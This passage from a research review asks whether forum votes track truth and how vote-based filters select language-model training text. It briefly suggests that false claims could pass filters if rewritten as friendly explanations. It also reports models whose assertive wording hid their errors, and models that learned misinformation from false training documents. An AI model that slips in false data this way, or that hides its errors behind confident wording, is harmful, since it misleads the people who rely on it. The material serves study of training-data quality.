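| Philosophy | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Code Golf's discussion site | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Corrected scores matched both substitutes better than raw scores did in about 80% of the 120 communities. But even the best match in the table, 0.26 between corrected scores and GPT-4o on Politics, is weak. Leaving ties aside, it means that the two agreed on which of two answers was better about 63% of the time, compared with 54% for raw scores and GPT-4o.

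The biases also varied between sites. Liu and colleagues found that voters on mathematics sites tended to follow the majority but were less affected by position, while voters on Politics were affected by position but followed the majority less. In the news-site experiment, by contrast, political discussions were among those that showed herding. A developer therefore can't use one correction for every forum.

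### Truth or unbiased approval

Neither substitute measures truth. A comment such as "thanks, this works" counts in an answer's favour even if the answer's code accepts every security certificate. The two substitutes are also not independent, because GPT-4o's input included the comments when it rated the answers. Commenters could see each answer's score and position, so the comments may share some of the votes' biases.

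The correction may be incomplete. It assumes that an answer's quality affects the next vote but not the earlier ones, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This assumption is hard to believe, since good answers presumably earned some of their earlier votes by being good. The method also has no data on people who read an answer and didn't vote. It can estimate whether position makes a vote more likely to be positive, but it can't recover the votes a good answer missed because few people scrolled down to it.

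Even a perfect correction would only show what people would approve of if they judged each answer separately and under equal conditions. The value q includes anything that makes people upvote an answer, such as clarity, humour, usefulness or agreement with what they already believe. In the jury theorem's terms, the correction can remove the effect of voters copying each other, but it can't make them more accurate. If only 40% of voters would recognise the right answer, removing the other influences would make the wrong answer win more reliably.

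Corrected scores could still be better evidence of truth than raw ones, especially where voters know the subject and the main problem is that good answers arrived late. Researchers could test this by correcting the scores of answers that experts have already checked and seeing whether the likelihood ratio rises. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran this test.

Such a test would be easier on Stack Exchange than on Reddit, because the correction requires the vote history, not just the final score. Stack Exchange's public archive records the day and the order of each vote. Reddit blurred its counts of upvotes and downvotes to deter spammers, and in 2014 it replaced them with a points total that is only roughly accurate.

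## Whether confident wording wins approval for wrong answers

Votes could favour wrong answers if wrong answers sound more confident than right ones and readers reward confidence even when it is unjustified. Forum data suggest that readers slightly prefer posts with fewer hedging words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". There is almost no evidence on whether wrong forum answers sound more confident, and nobody appears to have measured confidence, truth and votes on the same answers. The best evidence that confident wording hides mistakes comes from an experiment in which people rated text written by language models.

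### How large the effects would have to be

Suppose that 60% of a forum's wrong answers sound confident but only 40% of its right ones do. Suppose also that readers can't tell which answers are right, and that they upvote 50% of the answers that sound confident and 40% of the others.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound confident and get an upvote | 60% × 50% = 30% | 40% × 50% = 20% |
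| Sound unsure and get an upvote | 40% × 40% = 16% | 60% × 40% = 24% |
| All that get an upvote | 46% | 44% |

The likelihood ratio is 0.44 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.96, so wrong answers are slightly more likely to be upvoted than right ones. The gap of two percentage points is the product of a 20-point gap between wrong and right answers in how often they sound confident and a 10-point gap between confident and less confident answers in how often readers upvote them. If readers noticed the mistake in just one in ten of the wrong answers they would otherwise have upvoted, the ratio would rise to about 1.06. Confident wording can therefore easily make votes less informative, but it makes upvotes a sign of wrong answers only if its effects are large or readers hardly ever notice mistakes.

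### Certainty and doubt on Stack Exchange

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted phrases of certainty and doubt in the Stack Exchange part of the Pile, a popular collection of training text for language models. They reported that phrases of certainty such as "I'm sure" and "It must be" occur 104 times per million words in answers and 280 times in questions. Phrases of doubt such as "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occur 436 times in answers and 222 times in questions. These figures are totals for seven phrases of certainty and five of doubt, and a single phrase makes up most of each total:

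| Uses per million words | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| "I'm sure" or "I am sure" | 25.1 | 19.5 |
| "It must be" | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| All seven phrases of certainty | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| "It should be" | 34.3 | 68.2 |
| "It might be" | 10.3 | 33.6 |
| "It could be" | 12.3 | 28.3 |
| "Maybe it's" | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| All five phrases of doubt | 222.3 | 436.2 |

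Overall, forum answers contain fewer phrases of certainty and more phrases of doubt than questions do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if answers were typically overconfident. However, the difference in certainty depends entirely on "I know", which someone asking a question may use just to concede a point, as in "I know this is basic". Without it, phrases of certainty are about equally common in answers and questions (34.7 against 34.4). The difference in doubt is more robust, since the four phrases other than "I think" are still more than twice as common in answers.

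People also use phrases like "I'm sure" and "I think" for purposes other than reporting how sure they are. In a sample of questions containing "I'm sure", Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto found 34 in which askers used the phrase to admit ignorance or appeal to fellow members, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In 25 of the answers they read, "I think" politely introduced an instruction or correction, as in "I think you meant to write...". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, notes that speakers may strengthen a claim to persuade and hedge to be polite. An expert correcting a stranger may therefore hedge more than a novice who is guessing.

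These counts compare answers with questions and don't measure votes or whether answers are correct. The relevant comparison is between right and wrong answers, or between popular and unpopular ones. The counts also miss most confident writing, because an answer like "Use a dictionary here" sounds confident without using any of the twelve phrases. Those phrases occur about 79 times per thousand answers, so more than 90% of answers contain none of them.

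Keyword counts can even produce false patterns, so every word count in this field calls for caution. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) examines the financial commentary of the investor Ray Dalio. Keyword counts suggested that Dalio's certainty rose with his pessimism, but when a language model classified his statements by meaning, the link proved to be an artefact of the counting.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto made their counts to explain an odd result with the models of 2023. They added phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's" to trivia questions and let the model finish the sentence. Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases of doubt and 40% after phrases of certainty. GPT-4, tested on one set, was right 82% and 79% of the time. The researchers suggested that the models had learned from forums to associate doubt with answers and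 certainty with questions. This is possible, but the explanation relies partly on the count for "I know", and the experiment provides little evidence about current models.

### Whether wrong answers sound more confident

A proper test would need answers that one person has checked for truth and another has rated for confidence. The Qatar Living study can't provide that test because Mihaylova and colleagues put every answer that sounded unsure in the same class as the false ones.

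In *People on Drugs*, Mukherjee, Weikum and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2014) assumed that confident, objective wording is a sign that a claim is true. They wrote a program to judge claims about drug side effects on HealthBoards, a large health forum. It used the wording of the posts, information about their authors and the connections between users and claims, and it learned from expert databases which side effects were real. The program was right 82% of the time.

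One of their examples of a believable post states flatly that the contraceptive Depo-Provera reduces bone density. In a less believable one, the writer has "heard" that the sedative Xanax can have bad side effects and repeats what a friend said about ulcers. The program's 82% accuracy fits the assumption that confident claims are more often true, but doesn't prove it, because that accuracy comes from all the features together.

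The evidence about language models is clearer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave four-option multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023 and in most cases prompted them to say how certain they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. The models were badly overconfident, but their confident answers were still more likely to be right than their hesitant ones. If forum users are similar, readers who reward confidence will favour right answers on average, though they will also upvote many confident mistakes.

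The opposite pattern is most plausible for popular misconceptions. Someone who believes a misconception has no reason to hedge, while someone who knows the subject may add exceptions and conditions. Wrong answers could then sound more confident than correct ones on questions where most voters are also mistaken. No forum study covered here tests this.

### How readers respond to hedging

The most direct evidence about wording and votes comes from Reddit. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) studied posts on 100 boards between May and September 2020. They compared posts whose scores were in the top quarter for their board and month with bottom-half posts from the same board and day. They adjusted for each poster's earlier scores and activity, the time of posting and more than 100 features of the text.

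Each standard deviation increase in tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", lowered a post's odds of reaching the top quarter by 3%, which would reduce a 25% chance to about 24.4%. Readability had a far larger effect, raising the odds by 40% per standard deviation, while a higher share of questions lowered them by 29%. Tentative words also lowered a post's odds of receiving an award, which other users had to pay for, by 2%.

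Words of certainty were not among the significant predictors. Adverbs, including "very" and "really", raised the odds of a high score by 5% but lowered the odds of an award by 2%, so readers did not consistently reward emphasis either. Goyal and colleagues studied the posts that open threads, not the replies. Even after their adjustments, hedged posts may also have been worse in ways they didn't measure.

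On HealthBoards, members can thank a user for a helpful post. Mukherjee and colleagues found that users whose posts expressed confidence, pride, affection or other positive feelings received more thanks per post, while users who expressed doubt, asked questions or wrote about hypothetical cases received fewer. Confidence was one of many emotions on their list, and they compared users rather than answers to the same question. Someone who writes "I'm confident you'll get better" might earn thanks for kindness. The researchers warned that users who receive many thanks may still be wrong, so they didn't use these results in the program that judged side effects.

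Paid raters show a similar dislike of doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched four preference datasets that developers use in training. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. But expressions of certainty were also slightly less common in the preferred texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. The raters seem to have favoured plain statements over both. A reward model, which learns from such data to predict people's preferences, had a much stronger bias, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

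Plain statements also sound confident to readers. In another part of the study, 25 people played a trivia game about obscure capital cities. They saw only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers with confident openings, about as many of those with plain openings, and roughly 10% of those with hedged openings. On a forum, then, saying "I'm not sure" may lower approval of an answer more than saying "I'm certain" raises it.

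None of this shows that readers reward confidence apart from accuracy. People often hedge because they don't know the answer, so readers who mark down hedged answers may be marking down less accurate ones. To separate the effects of confidence and accuracy, researchers have to vary a text's tone themselves and check the text for errors.

### ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared its answers with the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources. ChatGPT's answers were fluent, but 52% of them contained errors.

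The preference figures come from a much smaller experiment. Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers to eight of these questions with human answers from Stack Overflow, shown in the same format and in random order. They could run the code and search the web, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, which produced 56 comparisons in total.

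The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, compared with 63% of all its answers (five of eight). That difference could easily be chance, because the programmers chose ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times. They still rated the human answers more correct on average, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

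Kabir and colleagues asked the programmers why they had missed errors. Seven said the explanations seemed logical and the solutions were thorough and easy to read, and six said they lacked expertise. However, familiarity with the topic was not significantly related to missing errors. Six programmers said style had affected their preferences. Four of them liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, and two liked the casual tone of the human answers.

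Confident wording may have influenced the programmers' choices, but the study can't isolate its effect. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used 10% fewer tentative words than people did, while the difference in words of certainty was not significant. ChatGPT's answers were also longer, more formal and more positive, and the programmers could tell which answer was ChatGPT's 81% of the time, any of which could have affected their choices. We don't know how Stack Overflow's own voters would have scored ChatGPT's answers, because the site banned such answers.

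These error rates are out of date. When Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4 a random sample of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, it answered six correctly. The chatbots of 2026 are far better at programming than either model, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one of them. Doctors also rated GPT-5's accuracy highly in the medical audit by Cornelisse and colleagues. When a model makes fewer mistakes, polished writing misleads people less often, though readers may also check less carefully.

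### Assertive wording and missed errors

The experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) comes closest to separating confidence from accuracy. Five language models answered how-to questions, summarised news articles and wrote product descriptions. For some texts, a hidden instruction told the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. One group of paid online workers scored the texts for quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the texts were. The researchers also carefully checked a sample for errors themselves.

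The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Instruction to the model | Texts in which workers marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% (12 of 59) |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% (14 of 57) |

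In more assertive texts, the researchers found more errors and the workers found fewer. The workers marked factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious texts, but less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones, though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

The difference in actual errors is less certain. With so few texts, 6 of 48 and 14 of 57 could differ by chance. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. They acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. But even if all three kinds of text had been equally accurate, the workers would still have reported about three times as many errors in the cautious texts as in the authoritative ones.

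Readers' overall impressions may explain part of this. In an earlier test, the researchers sometimes showed workers a text that a model had written for a different request. The workers marked more factual errors in these texts, although irrelevant statements can be true. They seem to have assumed that a bad text also had its facts wrong. An authoritative tone could have the opposite effect and lead readers to mark fewer errors.

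Assertive texts also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but the researchers couldn't tell which caused the other. Comparing the texts by instruction gives better evidence, because the researchers chose the tone. Texts written under an instruction to sound authoritative scored slightly higher than those with no instruction, and those written under an instruction to sound cautious scored lowest.

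Some of the cautious texts deserved their low scores. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin instead. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The low scores therefore reflect unhelpful content as well as tone, and the same may be true of hedged answers on forums.

Forum voters could be better or worse than these workers at noticing errors. Some know the subject well, and programmers can run the code. But nobody tells voters to look for errors, and many probably vote after a quick read. The experiment shows that assertive writing can hide mistakes from ordinary readers, but it didn't measure how often this happens on forums.

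### Whether votes favour confident mistakes

In comparisons so far, approved forum answers have not been wrong unusually often, as we would expect if voters strongly favoured confident mistakes. Approved programming answers were about as likely as others to have security holes or misuse libraries, and experts preferred the more upvoted of two Reddit answers somewhat more often than chance. A large general bias towards confident mistakes is therefore unlikely, but there could be a small one, perhaps offset by voters who recognise good answers.

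The effect of hedging on Reddit is also too small to make high votes meaningful evidence that an answer is false. Suppose the effect applied to answers as well, and true answers were a full standard deviation more tentative than false ones, which would be a big difference. If voters responded to nothing else, 24.4% of the true answers and 25% of the false ones would reach the top quarter by votes, a likelihood ratio of about 0.98. Word counts are a crude measure of tone, so the real effect could be several times larger, but it would still be modest.

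But an average can hide exceptions. Confident wording might matter little for a programming fix that readers can test, and much more for a medical or historical claim that they can't. Researchers could test this by collecting threads in which experts have identified one right answer and one wrong one. People who can't see the vote scores would rate how confident each answer sounds, and the researchers would adjust for which answer was posted first. If the wrong answer outscored the right one more often when it sounded more confident, voters would be rewarding confident wording even in wrong answers.

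## How votes enter the selection of training text

Developers have used forum votes to choose training text in three main ways. They have collected web pages that popular posts link to, kept forum answers with high scores, and trained quality filters to find other pages that resemble those answers. The filters have the widest influence, but their selections are the least likely to reflect voters' knowledge of what is true, because nobody voted on most of the selected pages.

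### What each method can pass on about truth

When developers keep high-scoring answers, the accuracy of the training text improves only to the extent that votes are linked to truth. If that link is as weak as the one between acceptance and security in the Java answers, developers gain almost no accuracy by selecting on score.

Selecting answers by a single minimum score across the forum favours busy threads, where answers collect more votes. Keeping only the top answer in each thread avoids this but favours answers posted early. A developer can also keep every answer and sort them by score, highest first. The model then trains on the wrong answers too, with no indication in the text that the order reflects approval.

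All of these rules require vote data. Stack Overflow's public archive includes it, but it is unclear whether the licences that forums sell to AI companies cover it.

Votes on links are weaker evidence. Someone who upvotes a Reddit post that links to an article may be reacting to the headline, and the research cited earlier found that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on. A false article can also be popular because people enjoy making fun of it.

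A quality filter can pass on even less, because it can recognise only textual features of approved answers, such as vocabulary and format. It can favour true pages only if they are written differently from false ones. The true and false replies about Qatar's visa limit differed mainly in the number of months, so a filter with no information about visa rules could not reliably score the true one higher.

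### Pages that Reddit users linked to

OpenAI used votes on links to build WebText, the training set for its language model GPT-2. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), says the training data was 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues write that they wanted a large and varied collection of pages. Much of the text in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, was unintelligible, and paying people to sort through it would have cost too much. The researchers therefore collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma.

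This produced 45 million links. The version OpenAI used for GPT-2 left out links created after December 2017 and contained slightly more than 8 million documents after the researchers removed duplicates and cleaned the text. They also removed Wikipedia pages because many test datasets draw on them.

Radford and colleagues described the karma rule as a rough sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", not as a check on accuracy. The threshold was only 3, so a handful of readers could decide whether a page got in.

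OpenAI didn't release WebText, but other researchers built a public imitation called OpenWebText. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1% of OpenWebText's 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, with about 1.5% each, followed by the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters, and the Daily Mail was also in the top ten.

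A collection with so much established journalism is probably more accurate than a random sample of the web. But voting may not be the reason, because Reddit users may post many links to large news sites anyway. To find out whether voting helped, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of pages from posts that reached 3 karma with that of pages from posts that didn't.

### GPT-3's quality filter

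For GPT-3, OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and trained a classifier to pick out the better pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's published description. They used 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as positive examples, and 240 million words from a random sample of Common Crawl as negative examples. The classifier gave each word or short phrase a weight based on which group it was more typical of, then combined the weights into a probability that a page belonged with the positive examples. It correctly classified 91.7% of documents held out from training.

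Reddit votes therefore influenced only a third of the positive examples, and only through the choice of links. A page could also get a high score by resembling an encyclopedia article or a novel. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI sampled pages for GPT-3 at random with a bias towards high scores instead of using a strict cutoff, so some low-scoring pages were included.

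### Reliable and unreliable news

Gururangan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether such a filter is more likely to select accurate text. They used a list of news outlets rated for factual reliability, which earlier researchers had collected from a media-rating website. They then ran their rebuilt filter on about 9,900 articles from reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones.

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test showed no significant difference between the scores of articles from reliable and unreliable outlets (p = 0.085). The test measures the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that pass any given cutoff. With this many articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of about two percentage points, so nearly the same share of articles from each group would have passed, whatever cutoff a developer had set.

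If about half of the articles passed, a two-point gap would mean a likelihood ratio between roughly 0.96 and 1.04 as evidence that an article came from a reliable outlet. The same gap could matter more with a much stricter cutoff. If 10% of the articles from reliable outlets passed and 8% of the others did, the ratio would be 1.25. The p-value also understates the uncertainty, because articles from the same outlet tend to be alike and so aren't fully independent evidence.

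The labels apply to outlets, not articles, and both kinds of outlet publish a mix of true and false articles. Suppose 20% of articles from unreliable outlets are false, compared with 5% from reliable ones, and a filter passes 50% of true articles and 40% of false ones. It would then pass 48% of articles from unreliable outlets and 49.5% from reliable ones. This filter would be mildly useful for finding true articles, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, yet the 1.5-point gap between the two kinds of outlet would be smaller than the gap Gururangan and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

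The result is therefore good evidence that the filter doesn't keep out unreliable outlets. It also makes it unlikely that the filter rejects most false articles, unless such articles are rare even at unreliable outlets. But it doesn't rule out a weak preference for either true or false articles.

### What raised a page's score

Differences in subject matter may have hidden a small effect of accuracy in the news test. To see what else affected the scores, Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on articles from American high school newspapers. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher, after adjustment for length and pronoun use. If unreliable outlets write more about politics than reliable ones do, the higher scores for political articles could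 have offset a penalty for false content.

A piece twice as long as another also scored about 9 points higher, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a score by about 5 points. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average, though each of these effects was modest.

The filter's scores also matched human grades poorly, with a correlation of 0.12 between the two across 12,100 essays from an English language exam. The exam question had a much larger effect on the filter's score. Writing about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are raised an essay's predicted score by 67 points compared with the baseline question. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group scored low, perhaps because people answered with personal stories.

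These findings show that a page's score depended heavily on its subject and style, which don't guarantee that its facts are correct. They don't isolate the influence of votes, because the filter's positive examples also included Wikipedia and books.

### The DataComp-LM filter, step by step

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used votes on the answers themselves. They wanted to compare ways of choosing training text fairly, so they trained models in the same way on different selections from Common Crawl. Their best filter used popular answers from ELI5, the Reddit board for simple explanations, as examples of good text. They built and applied it as follows:

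1. They extracted the text of Common Crawl pages, removed spam and other unsuitable pages with simple rules, and removed many duplicates.
2. From ELI5 they took posts with a score of at least 0 and at least three comments, provided the best comment had a score of at least 5. They joined each question to its highest-scoring answer and chose the longest one in a tie.
3. They added 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and responses for training AI assistants. This made 200,000 positive examples in total, so about half came from ELI5.
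4. As negative examples they took 200,000 random web pages that had already passed a similar set of simple rules.
5. They trained fastText, a small and very fast text classifier, to tell the two groups apart from single words and pairs of neighbouring words.
6. They ran the classifier over their pool of web pages. It gave each page a probability of belonging with the positive examples, and they kept the 10% of pages with the highest probabilities.

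The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, contains about 3.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 3.2 billion documents, or roughly 32,000 documents for every ELI5 answer among the filter's examples. Models trained on text chosen this way did better on standard tests than models trained on text chosen using Wikipedia or examples modeled on GPT-3's, so other developers adopted the filter.

The ELI5 rules make some sense for finding popular explanations. Requiring three comments means the top answer usually had some competition, though a comment may be a joke or a follow-up question. A minimum score of 5 excludes answers that hardly anyone liked. But the tie-break favors longer answers, and as on other forums, the top answer may have ranked first partly because it was posted early. The experts described earlier found such answers mostly accurate but often incomplete.

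The cutoff is relative, so 10% of the pages pass however good or bad the pool is. Li and colleagues also tried keeping 15% or 20%, but the resulting models did slightly worse on most of the tests.

### How little the votes contribute

The negative examples largely determine what a classifier learns. Li and colleagues used random web pages as negatives. The easiest way to tell an ELI5 answer from a random page is that the answer explains something to a person who asked, while the page may be a product list or a church newsletter. If they had used unpopular ELI5 answers instead, the classifier would have had to learn what distinguishes answers that voters like from answers they don't.

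If voters judged perfectly and every ELI5 answer in the set were true, the classifier could in principle learn some signs of falsehood, such as the vocabulary of miracle cures, because random web pages surely contain more false statements. But it would still have no examples of clear, friendly explanations that are wrong, so it would probably give a high score to a web page containing one.

If voters often chose wrong answers over right ones, the filter might hardly change, because wrong and right ELI5 answers use much the same words. A filter trained on the second-best answer in each thread might select nearly the same pages. Researchers could easily test this, but Li and colleagues compared only four sets of positive examples: Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 (a newer collection of pages linked from Reddit), a mixture of these two with books, and the combination of OpenHermes and ELI5. None of these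 comparisons isolates the effect of ELI5's votes, or even of ELI5 itself.

Li and colleagues checked whether their filters' choices matched human judgments. They asked 16 AI students and professors to label 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model. Three people labeled each document, and on average two of them gave the same label 71% of the time. The best and worst fastText filters both scored about 0.73 for agreement with the majority label, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different method, which prompted a language model to rate whether each document was suitable, scored higher, at 0.82, but produced a worse training set.

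These labels don't measure truth either. The readers' instructions were to consider whether a document would help with tasks such as reading comprehension or writing a letter, and whether it contained harmful content. The instructions didn't include checking facts. One example of a good document was a bland article on the pros and cons of buying a travel book.

### Which datasets still use the filter

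The DataComp-LM filter remained in use in 2025 and 2026, often alongside others. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM dataset of about 10 trillion tokens that was built with the unchanged filter. IBM combined it with a second fastText classifier, for which 95% of the positive examples were synthetic textbooks, stories and similar documents, and with measures of how readable a page is and how efficiently it breaks down into tokens. About two thirds of the starting text was kept, so each filter was much less decisive than in DCLM-Baseline.

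*MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small language models, lists ELI5 and OpenHermes 2.5 among the positive examples for a new fastText filter. The others include educational material, synthetic textbooks and web pages that a language model had rated highly. Votes on ELI5 therefore still influenced the choice of examples, but only for a smaller part of them.

Pages selected by the filter can also end up in other datasets. Zyda-2, a collection of 5 trillion tokens, combines DCLM-Baseline with several other datasets and filters the result again. Its users may train on pages that a classifier picked because they resemble popular Reddit answers, even if those users never work with vote data directly.

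In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) still call the DataComp-LM filter widely used, but they found that it keeps too little text related to programming. This fits the filter's positive examples, since everyday explanations rarely contain code. A filter built on Reddit votes may therefore discard many pages like those on Stack Overflow, where readers can test an answer by running the code.

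It is unknown how much the leading chatbots depend on such filters. Li and colleagues point out that even companies that let anyone download their models often describe the training data only in outline.

### What has replaced votes

The main alternative is to have a language model rate pages, which doesn't use forum votes directly. For FineWeb-Edu, a popular dataset of educational web pages, the developers had a large model score sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores, because running the large one on the whole web would cost too much.

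Other developers choose pages that resemble the tests they will use to judge their models. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) replaced the OpenHermes and ELI5 classifier with such a method and got slightly better test results. Ma and colleagues propose a method that needs no examples of good text. It picks the pages that differ most from those already chosen, so that the collection covers more subjects and styles.

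None of these methods checks facts. A page can have educational value and contain an error, and a page that resembles a science question may give the wrong answer. Choosing for variety could even bring in more false pages, since unusual claims are often unusual because they are wrong. Ma and colleagues measured variety and test results but not whether the pages were accurate, so their study can't show whether this happens.

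### Filters that reward style

Research from 2025 and 2026 has made it clearer what a high filter score means. Nait Saada and colleagues started from the mathematics of an ideal classifier. If it trains on equal numbers of positive examples and ordinary web pages, its score for a type of page is

score = (share among positive examples) ÷ (share among positive examples + share on the web)

Suppose how-to guides make up 20% of the positive examples and 10% of the web, while physics explanations make up 5% of the examples and 0.5% of the web. The guides score 20 ÷ (20 + 10), or 0.67, and the physics explanations score 5 ÷ (5 + 0.5), or 0.91. The filter therefore selects pages that are unusual for the web rather than those most typical of the approved text.

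The ranking depends on a likelihood ratio that compares positive examples with the web. The likelihood ratio used earlier to measure whether votes indicate truth compares correct answers with wrong ones, so a page can have a very high value for one ratio and a value of 1 for the other.

To test the theory, Nait Saada and colleagues filtered a large web collection with several sets of positive examples, including OpenHermes and ELI5 combined. They trained small language models on the selected pages and measured how well the models predicted the text of the positive examples. If stricter filtering selected pages more like the examples, the predictions should have kept improving. With OpenHermes and ELI5, as with most of the other sets, the predictions improved at first and then got worse as the filter became stricter. For two of the other sets, the strictest filters gave worse predictions than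 no filtering.

So even if popular ELI5 answers were unusually accurate, a strict filter wouldn't necessarily select pages like them. The DataComp-LM filter uses fastText, a different kind of classifier from the one the researchers used, so it may behave somewhat differently, but the argument about ratios applies to both.

They also asked whether the scores reflect general quality. They reasoned that training on better text should help a model predict worse text too. This mostly held when they deliberately made some documents worse by scrambling the word order, but not when they ranked text by a filter's scores. They concluded that the scores are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject. In their view, the filters are useful mainly for removing bad pages, and a filter that does this could still let through many well-written false ones.

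In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They scored both versions with three filters that imitate a language model's ratings of educational value. A page needed a score of 3 to pass.

| Filter | Average score before rewriting | Average score after rewriting | Pages that passed only after rewriting |
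|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the difference hardly matters. With that filter, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined. Some of the increase may be justified, because a well-organised page can teach more than a messy one. The language model may also have added or dropped information despite its instructions. But if it mostly followed those instructions, the pages were no truer than before, and several thousand of them now qualified as training text.

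The large models that supply the ratings may be part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 pages by the same written criteria as a language model, and the students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average. The researchers had chosen pages whose filter scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary pages.

These filters don't use votes, so the experiment doesn't show how the DataComp-LM filter would respond. A Wikipedia style might lower a page's score from that filter, since ELI5 answers are more conversational. But the filter relies on words and word pairs, so a change of wording can change its scores. Someone who wanted to get a false claim into training data could try rewriting it as a friendly explanation, and many people who sincerely believe a false claim already write that way.

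## What popular and vote-selected text does to a model's truthfulness

A false page that passes a filter does harm only if a model learns something false from it. Experiments show that models can learn false claims from training text, but no study appears to have measured whether selecting that text by votes makes a model more or less truthful. The closest experiments either compare filters by the resulting models' scores on general tests, or train models on popular tweets and test the models' reasoning.

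### How errors in text become errors in a model

Popular text can make a model less truthful most simply through repetition. A model in pretraining learns to predict the next word, so it gives more probability to statements it has seen often. If most pages about a question make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the model's most likely answer.

Mistakes that differ from page to page seem to do less damage than consistent ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on text with contradictory answers to the same questions. When the wrong answers were random, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the right answer more than its frequency in the text would explain, scoring 59.0%. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer did no better than chance. When the wrong answers followed a consistent false rule, models of every size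 generally showed no preference for the truth. However, the truth was favoured over one false rule of a different kind, so it is unclear which false rules remove the preference.

Careless mistakes on a forum resemble the random errors because different people make different ones, while a popular misconception resembles the consistent false rule. A model may therefore be least able to ignore the mistakes that voters are most likely to share.

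Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matched true ones. One test used Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts inflated a count and misleadingly described it as arrests for arson. Models trained on them said people had been arrested for arson even when the models no longer repeated the inflated number. The wording had this effect even when the researchers kept the number in the training text at 24. Training on true corrections restored the fact but not the decisions that depended on it. Direct questions can therefore miss some of the harm, and corrections elsewhere in the training text may not undo all of it.

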